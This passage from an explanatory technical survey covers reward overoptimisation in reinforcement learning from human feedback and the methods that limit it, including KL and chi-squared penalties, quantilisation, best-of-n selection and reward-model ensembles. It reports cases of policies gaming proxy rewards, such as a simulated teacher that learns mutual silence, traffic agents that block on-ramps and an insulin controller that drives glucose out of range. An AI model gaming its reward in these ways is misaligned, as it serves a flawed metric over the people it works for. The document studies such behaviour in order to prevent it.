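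The simplest protection is to cap the proxy reward. If no output can score more than $M$ above the average, a policy that produces high scorers with probability $p$ gains at most $pM$. A cap is harmless only when the extreme scores are errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no incentive to account for gains or losses beyond the cap.

### What an imitator leaves possible

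The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, but designers care whether the optimised policy does things those people would never do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation model and still do such things.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator is still excellent, since the divergence of the people's behaviour from its predictions is only 0.001 nats. A policy that always takes the action is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the imitator, which is within many KL budgets, but its divergence from the people's behaviour is infinite. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy that is close to a good imitator is not guaranteed to be close to the people it imitates.

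A careful imitator can't simply set these probabilities to zero. It has seen a finite amount of behaviour, and in an unfamiliar situation it has little basis for ruling anything out. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data. It gives an explanation a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that expresses it, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. (This is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out.)

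For any program that predicts how people act, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behaviour until some event $E$ happens, and from then on predicts whatever earns a high proxy reward. If $E$ has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour either one. The longer program's weight relative to the shorter one is still $2^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra length in bits.

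After $E$, the imitator therefore assigns at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to the high-reward behaviour. A policy that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, over the rest of the task. If the extra program took 30 bits, the divergence would be at most 21 nats. The extra program includes a description of the reward function, a test for $E$, a target reward level, and a fixed amount of code for the search. A program that searches for whatever scores highest can be short, even though the behaviour it finds may look complicated.

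This idea underlies Cohen and colleagues' first theorem, which holds however safe or well behaved the imitated people were. The bound also does not grow with the length of the task. Because $E$ must be unprecedented, more training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

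The theorem implies a safety risk only if nearly maximal proxy reward involves bad behaviour and the optimiser is capable enough to find that behaviour. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether an optimiser could exploit a real one in a similar way. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral serving as both the student and the reference policy. The policy earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive sentiment of each student reply, and the episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

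The policy had a built-in KL limit of 10 nats per episode in one set of runs and 20 in another. In both sets, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. The policy used much of its KL allowance in the first few turns to start a pattern of mutual silence, which Mixtral then continued with little further KL divergence. With 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it couldn't reliably produce the silence.

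GPT-3.5 compared the teacher's behaviour in pairs of transcripts and judged the 10-nat policy better than plain Mixtral in 15.3 per cent of pairs, and the 20-nat policy better in 11.3 per cent. A budget of 10 nats can make an event certain if its original probability was about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would consist of a teacher repeatedly ignoring the student, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

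The experiment supports the claim that a policy can adopt a simple, unwanted pattern while keeping a small KL divergence from an imitator. It does not test whether nearly optimal behaviour is always simple to describe, and silence was simple here for other reasons. The experiment also used only one artificial task, with a crude reward. One of the four 10-nat runs earned much less reward than the others and was excluded as insufficiently optimised.

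### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most probable explanations of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three explanations remain:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Third explanation | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
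| Answer the question | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ask what the student means | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.79. The remaining 0.21 is the probability of stopping to ask a person for help, which grows when the explanations disagree. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the explanations and assign some probability to silence.

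If the set includes the true explanation, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy's divergence from people's behaviour is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a budget of 10 nats keeps the policy within 10 nats of people's behaviour. Under any finite budget, the policy therefore cannot take an action that people would never take. The set includes the true explanation with high probability if the threshold for dropping explanations is low enough.

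A lower threshold also means more requests for help. The known guarantee is that the cube of the help probability has a finite sum over time. The probability must therefore tend to zero, but it can do so slowly. If it fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for example, the system would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

In 2024 nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test one. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe could happen, because every network might leave out the same possibility. Even a perfect version would need people on call, and it might prevent some useful behaviour that goes beyond what people do.

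### Small changes over a long task

The teacher experiment also shows why engineers should watch the total divergence over an episode as well as the average per token. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token, but the policy can use most of it on one early change that affects everything afterwards. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes but kept the total budget the same, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower.

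In other tasks, the policy never makes a large change at any single step. Consider a controller that moves some level up or down by one unit each time it acts. The reference policy chooses each direction half the time, and the optimised policy goes up 60 per cent of the time. Each action adds only 0.02 nats:

$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.02.$$

After 1,000 steps, the reference policy is typically within about 60 units of where it started, while the optimised policy has risen by about 200. The divergence averages 0.02 nats per action, but it adds up to 20 nats over the 1,000 steps. If the policy earns a mistaken proxy reward at every step it spends at a high level, a small penalty per action may not be enough to prevent the drift.

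*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports an example from a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy looked close to the reference policy at each decision because it usually gave only slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

Their alternative is to compare the situations the policies reach. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. Its average reward is the sum of $\mu_\pi(s,a) R(s,a)$ over all states and actions. So if the reward is bounded, two policies with nearly the same occupancy measure earn nearly the same reward. Similar action probabilities don't guarantee this, because the policies may still spend their time in different states.

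Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

which punishes a move into rare territory more severely. In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, moving from 90 and 10 per cent to 50 and 50 gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.8, against 0.51 nats of KL divergence. If the second answer started at 0.1 per cent, the figures are 249 and 2.76.

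With this measure they can put a lower limit on true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ be the optimised policy's gains in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta_R \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\hat r} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

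To prove this, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with true reward on reference behaviour and has variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of distribution can raise the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\text{variance} \times \chi^2}$, so the remainder can add at most $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy's average. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from true reward.

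Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations. At a chi-squared divergence of 6.25, the penalty term is $0.6 \times 2.5 = 1.5$, so true reward has risen by at least $0.5/0.8 \approx 0.63$ standard deviations. At a divergence of 16, the term is 2.4 and the lower bound is −0.5, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the weight of the penalty as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, so a weaker correlation needs a stronger penalty. Designers have to estimate $r$ because they can't observe the true reward directly.

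The same inequality closes the heavy-tail loophole, provided the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference policy. In the earlier table, with $q = t^{-3}$, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1 per cent gave a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about 100,000.

Occupancy measures are harder to use than action probabilities because there is usually no formula for them. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the optimised policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The training algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever this ratio is high, and alternates between updating the policy and updating the discriminator.

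Tests of the method used proxy rewards with known flaws. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left the other drivers stuck. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
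|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The difference is largest for glucose, where the action penalty gave no improvement over the reference policy and the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. In pandemic control, both achieved less than half of the possible improvement. A version of the occupancy penalty that compared only states did worse than the action penalty in traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer without access to the true reward would have to find some other way.

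A chatbot that gives a single response has no later states for its actions to influence, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. Chi-squared divergence did slightly better than KL divergence in a chatbot test, with gold scores of 16.94 and 16.81, but scores varied between runs by more than that difference. Penalising occupancy rather than actions should matter more for systems that hold long conversations or use tools.

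### Staying within the reward model's training data

All these penalties use distance from a reference policy as a proxy for how well the reward model's training data covers a response. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to model the distribution of that data instead.

They keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token and train it on the responses in the comparison data, alongside the usual training on people's choices. This gives a distribution $b(a \mid s)$ over the next token $a$ after the text so far, $s$. A token is supported if its probability under $b$ is above zero. (A language model gives every token some positive probability, so in practice this requires a cut-off.)

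The method changes the value of a token, meaning the total reward that the policy can expect after choosing it:

$$Q_b(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[Q_b(s',a')] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $a'$ is the policy's next choice, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. Once it does, supported tokens have the same values as in ordinary training.

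Before testing the method, Dai and colleagues checked whether the proxy was less accurate on responses with unsupported tokens. They compared responses produced during ordinary training with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, using a gold reward model to determine which was better. The proxy picked the better response 75.9 per cent of the time when the new response used only supported tokens, about the same as on its test data. When the new response included an unsupported token, accuracy fell to 58.1 per cent. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

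They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. With the new method, the gold score rose throughout training and ended higher than with plain PPO, a KL penalty or an ensemble of reward models. It was still rising at KL divergences where the penalised runs had begun to overoptimise. This is evidence that much of the movement a KL penalty discourages is safe, if it is in the right direction.

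The judge was itself another model, and checking token by token only approximates coverage. Each token can plausibly follow the last few even when the whole response is unlike anything people compared. The model of the training data is also an imitator, so it can assign some probability to simple behaviour that never appeared in that data, the weakness Cohen and colleagues describe. If a prompt is unlike those in the comparison data, there may be no supported response to choose, a case Dai and colleagues leave for future work.

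### Closeness inside the model

Another objection to KL divergence is that it compares the probabilities of exact words. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" mean much the same but share no words, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for comparing a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its final layer computes from a text.

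One approach adds a penalty to DPO or to SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference policy. The policy and a frozen reference model process the same preferred and rejected responses, and discriminator networks learn to tell the two models' representations apart. The policy learns to make its representations hard to distinguish from the reference model's while still fitting people's choices.

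The gains on a standard test of chat quality were small but consistent. The length-corrected win rate of a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 27.8 to 29.7 per cent with DPO and from 36.0 to 36.7 per cent with SimPO. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points with DPO and 2.2 with SimPO. Two simpler types of discriminator did slightly worse than DPO alone.

Jiang and colleagues also sampled responses at high temperatures, which make unlikely words more common. On these responses, the discriminator's scores had correlations of 0.59 and 0.52 with those of a stronger reward model, compared with 0.14 and −0.50 for an ordinary reward model. A measure of how normal a response looks internally may therefore remain informative on garbled text where a learned reward does not.

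It is unclear whether the method would prevent overoptimisation. The penalty compares how the policy and the reference model represent responses from a fixed dataset, so it does not cover the new responses the policy writes. Jiang and colleagues did not optimise a policy against a separate reward model long enough to see whether true reward fell. They acknowledge that the policy may inherit the reference model's faults, and that internal and word-level penalties may work best together.

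## Choosing among samples instead of training the policy

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and selects only from responses sampled from it. The chance of drawing a given response at least once in n samples is at most n times its reference probability, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was.

In practice this rules out gibberish. The 200-token nonsense response used earlier to test the KL penalty has a reference probability of $10^{-800}$, so it would not appear at any feasible n, whatever its score. The protection is much weaker against mistakes that the policy occasionally makes. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates. At least one such response appears among the samples for about 0.16 per cent of queries with 16 samples, 9.5 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 50,000.

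### The exact distribution

Rank the possible outputs from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and let $F_i$ be the total reference probability of the first $i$. All n samples fall among the first $i$ outputs with probability $F_i^n$. The best of them is therefore output $i$ with probability

$$q_n(i) = F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n.$$

When there are very many outputs and each is improbable, the best-of-n distribution becomes the density $nF^{n-1}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives.

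For the five outputs used earlier to illustrate the KL penalty, the values of $F$ are 0.5, 0.8, 0.96, 0.995 and 1. With eight samples, the best output, c, has probability $0.96^8 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.55$. The reward model overrates d and e, which are rare at first:

| Samples | Probability of c | Probability of d | Probability of e | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
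| 4 | 0.440 | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.554 | 0.239 | 0.039 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.492 | 0.403 | 0.077 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.073 | 0.652 | 0.274 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The peak of 0.68 is slightly higher than the 0.67 that the KL penalty reached at a similar divergence. The penalised policy made e about 11 times more likely, while best-of-8 can make it at most 8 times more likely. The tilted distribution gives the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, but not necessarily the most true reward.

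Keeping n small does not help if the reward model overrates a common output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* tests a second proxy on the same outputs. This proxy gives its highest score to output *a*, which is worthless and makes up half of what the reference policy produces. True reward then falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with two samples and to 0.05 with four.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related method called a quantiliser (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution $D$ by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction $q$ of $D$'s probability. $D$ might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. With $q = 1$, the quantiliser imitates $D$. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, its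 choice approaches the highest-scoring action that $D$ can produce.

The appeal is a limit on harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of action $a$. The quantiliser gives each action above the cut-off a probability of $D(a)/q$ and each action below it zero. An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is at most $D(a)/q$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

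Suppose one action in 10,000 under $D$ does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none, so the average harm is 0.1. In the worst case, every harmful action ranks in the top 1 per cent. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ then takes a harmful action one time in 100, and the average harm is 10, which is exactly the bound. If harmful actions are no more common at the top than elsewhere, the average stays at 0.1. A full maximiser might take a harmful action every time, which would raise the average to 1,000. The bound also reaches 1,000 at $q = 0.0001$, so a very small $q$ gives no protection.

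Taylor also proved that no other method does better with the same information. Suppose the designer knows only that $D$'s average cost is at most $k$. All of that cost might come from the action whose probability the new policy increases by the largest factor. To guarantee a cost of at most $k/q$, the policy must therefore make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $D$. Under that cap, the policy gets the most proxy reward by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions to the limit first, as a quantiliser does.

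On the five outputs, $q = 0.2$ cuts off just below c and gives a true reward of 0.79, which is higher than with any value of n. This is partly luck, because the result depends on where the cut falls. With $q = 0.04$, only d and e remain, and the true reward is 0.36.

Best-of-n satisfies the same cost bound as quantilization, with n in place of $1/q$. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as simpler and almost as good.

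The guarantee depends heavily on $D$, whose average cost has to be low to begin with. If $D$ is an imitator like the one discussed earlier, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to an action people never take, quantilisation with $q = 0.01$ could raise that chance to 1 in 10.

Taylor's guarantee also requires that actions have no hidden benefits, only hidden harms. If some actions have large hidden benefits and others have equally large hidden harms, $D$ can look harmless on average while everything in its top 1 per cent is harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to hidden benefits with a known upper limit, but shows that if neither benefits nor harms are limited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

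The method is also weak when choices are repeated, as MIRI acknowledges. Ten successive choices with $q = 0.1$ can make one particular sequence $10^{10}$ times more likely. Ranking whole trajectories avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them.

Carey tested the idea on three control tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel without falling. The quantilisers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. On all three tasks they earned more true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better on the robot task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee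 applied.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, objects that the method provides little optimisation for the risk. Choosing from the top 1 per cent provides less than 7 bits of selection, but hidden costs may rise a hundredfold. The post suggests that a bigger model trained for longer would probably gain more.

### Softening the choice

Best-of-n always takes the top score, even when it leads by a hair. Soft best-of-n draws n samples and then picks among them at random, choosing sample $i$ with probability

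$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that, for fixed $\beta$, it converges to the tilted distribution that is optimal under a KL penalty as n grows. On the five outputs with $\beta = 1/6$, the true reward therefore approaches 0.67 as n grows, rather than 0.10.

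Engineers then have two numbers to tune. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues propose a version with only one, best-of-Poisson, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If each score is replaced by its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, the output distribution stays within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. Changing $\mu$ therefore has nearly the same effect as training a new policy for each $\beta$.

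The HedgeTune algorithm chooses n, $\beta$ or $\mu$ using a set of outputs with known true rewards. It relies on a theorem that, as n or $\mu$ grows, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an output is good only if its proxy reward lies between the 82nd and 90th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.9th. Best-of-n then returns a good output 8 per cent of the time at $n = 1$, 24 per cent at $n = 7$, 5 per cent at $n = 50$ and 25 per cent at $n = 700$. The theorem holds for best-of-n if average true reward has at most one peak or trough across the proxy ranking. This condition may often be met, but plotting the whole curve is safer than stopping at the first peak.

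### Why more samples eventually hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how good best-of-n can be when the reward model has a known average error. Let $\epsilon^2$ be its mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Best-of-n is competing with some better policy $\pi^*$, and the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

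is large if $\pi^*$ relies on responses that the reference policy rarely writes. Leaving out constant factors, the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\epsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term covers the risk that none of the n samples is as good as what $\pi^*$ would write, and it shrinks as n grows. The second comes from the reward model's errors. Choosing among n samples makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected responses is at most $n\epsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the second term is 0.04 with 16 samples, 0.32 with 1,000, and 1 with 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the actual shortfall grows at roughly this rate.

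They prove that any selection method must sometimes fall short by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\epsilon^2}$. For best-of-n with the ideal n, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall scales as $(C\epsilon^2)^{1/3}$. If $C$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, these quantities are about 0.03 and 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Best-of-n gets close to the optimum when the largest value of $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is not much bigger than $C$, as with questions that have right and wrong answers. If a tenth of the reference policy's answers are correct and $\pi^*$ gives only those, in the same proportions, the ratio is 10 for each correct answer, and a modest multiple of 10 samples is about right. The largest ratio can be much bigger than $C$ when $\pi^*$ puts much more weight on a few excellent responses than on good ones.

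For those cases they propose InferenceTimePessimism, which uses a chi-squared penalty in place of a KL one. Each response gets the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left\{\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta},\ 0\right\}.$$

The algorithm draws n responses and sets the cut-off $\lambda$ so that their average weight is 1. It then goes through the responses in turn, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. The weight grows linearly with the score, so an extremely high score has much less influence than under a KL penalty, where the weight grows exponentially. How cautious the algorithm is depends only on $\beta$, and a larger n only makes the sampling more accurate. On the five outputs with $\beta = 0.05$, true reward settles at 0.75 however many samples the algorithm draws. With $\beta = 0.001$ it settles at 0.26, so $\beta$ still has to be chosen sensibly.

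In tests on school mathematics with up to 8,192 samples per question, the benefit depended on the reward model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with taking a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest, best-of-n raised it by 13.1 per cent and the new method by 12.4 per cent. These figures use the best $\beta$ for each case, and many of the differences across tasks were within the noise.

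### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A chi-squared penalty treats two equally likely responses with the same score alike, even if the reward model is far more reliable on one of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of each response separately, adapting a technique that makes game-playing programs explore. In that technique, a network learns to predict some fixed quantity, and the program gets a bonus where the prediction is poor, which suggests that the situation is new. Yu and colleagues instead penalise responses for which the prediction is poor.

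The fixed quantity is the reward model's own internal representation of a response, taken from one of its middle layers. A small predictor network learns to reproduce that representation on ordinary responses from the policy, which requires prompts but no human labels. At selection time, each response gets the score

$$r(y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(y) - T(y) \rVert^2,$$

where $T(y)$ is the reward model's representation, $P(y)$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The response with the highest adjusted score wins.

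They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per question. The predictor was trained only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
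|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking response worked best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model performing poorly on harder questions, so these two results provide little evidence about combining a penalty with a useful reward.

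Some of the gain may come from better formatting. The prompts ask for the final answer in a set format, and in one example the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored it near the top of 1,000 candidates. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th, while a short, correct and properly formatted answer to another question rose from 976th to first.

At 512 samples, the best accuracy was 81.0 per cent when the predictor was trained to match the reward model's representation, but 74.9 per cent when it was trained to match a randomly initialised network, the usual target in exploration work. A larger predictor matched the reward model's representation more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

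The predictor learns from the policy's typical responses, not from the comparisons that trained the reward model, so it measures whether a response is likely and only indirectly whether the reward model's training data cover it. A fixed policy also cannot learn to get around the penalty, as a policy trained against it might.

### When to select and when to train

Selection avoids the large one-time computation of training but uses more compute on every query. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per query. If a training run takes as much compute as generating 3 million responses, selection uses less in total for the first 200,000 queries, ignoring the compute needed for scoring. The samples can be generated in parallel, so users need not wait 16 times as long.

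Selection is also much easier to adjust. An engineer who finds that 64 samples is too many can switch to 8 right away, or use different numbers for different kinds of prompt, whereas changing a KL penalty requires another training run. One large set of scored and checked responses is enough to estimate the result for every smaller number of samples. When a selected response exploits the reward model, only that response is affected, because the policy isn't trained on it. A policy trained against the reward model may repeat the exploit on every similar prompt until someone retrains it or restores an older version.

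These advantages matter little if the policy rarely produces a good response. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples will almost never include a solution, and training is the better choice. Selection suits cases where the policy already does well fairly often and the reward model scores its good responses above its bad ones. It also requires candidates that can be discarded, such as a chatbot's drafts. A robot can't undo its attempts at pouring coffee, so it has to choose among predicted trajectories instead.

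## Lowering the score where the reward model is uncertain

Unlike a KL penalty, pessimism lowers the proxy reward only where the reward model is uncertain, so the policy maximises a cautious estimate instead of the best guess.

Lowering the score where the reward model is uncertain requires a measure of uncertainty, which an ordinary reward model does not supply because it returns only a single number for each answer. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B does not provide this measure either, since it is calculated from the same two scores. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more labels would reduce it. People also disagree about some answers that appear many times in the reward model's training data, and a cautious score should not necessarily penalise those.

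### Rules for combining several reward models

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task with some random variation. Where the data settle the answer, the members should agree. Elsewhere their scores depend partly on chance and may differ. Suppose three members score two outputs:

| Rule | Scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 | Scores of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.0 |
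|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.00 |
| Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 2.00 | −0.33 |

Scoring by the mean ranks the two outputs equally. Averaging reduces one member's error but doesn't remove it. In an ensemble of five, a member that overrates an output by 10 points still raises the mean by 2, and an optimiser will tend to find such outputs.

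The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. It has nothing to tune, but it also rejects good outputs that a single member happens to underrate. (The cautious imitator described earlier applies the same rule to probabilities.)

Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean score makes the penalty adjustable, but the right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ must be halved to keep the same ranking.

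Comparing members also requires a common zero point, but training on comparisons allows each member's scores for a prompt to be shifted by any constant. A member whose scores were all shifted up by 3 might never supply the minimum, however useful its ranking was. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss, proportional to $(r(A) + r(B))^2$ for each compared pair. This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero and barely affects the gap between them.

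### Two early tests on language models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs the researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree with one another roughly that often.

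The best-of-n experiments used proxies of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 samples per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30 per cent higher than the single reward models' average with clean labels, and about 75 per cent higher with noisy labels. Scoring by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty produced no overoptimisation in either case, but scoring by the mean did when the labels were noisy.

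Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Both cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it completely also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold score. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues had to raise the coefficient to 0.2, which lowered the gold score noticeably.

They also tracked how much the members disagreed during the PPO runs. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20 per cent when it optimised the mean minus 0.1 times the variance. So a policy that optimises the mean does drift towards outputs on which the members disagree, and penalising the variance can largely prevent this.

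Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. But four reward models need about four times the memory and scoring compute of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces these requirements by putting three scoring layers on one shared network. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this version avoided much of the decline in gold score that a single reward model produced. The drawback is that members that share a network have fewer ways to differ.

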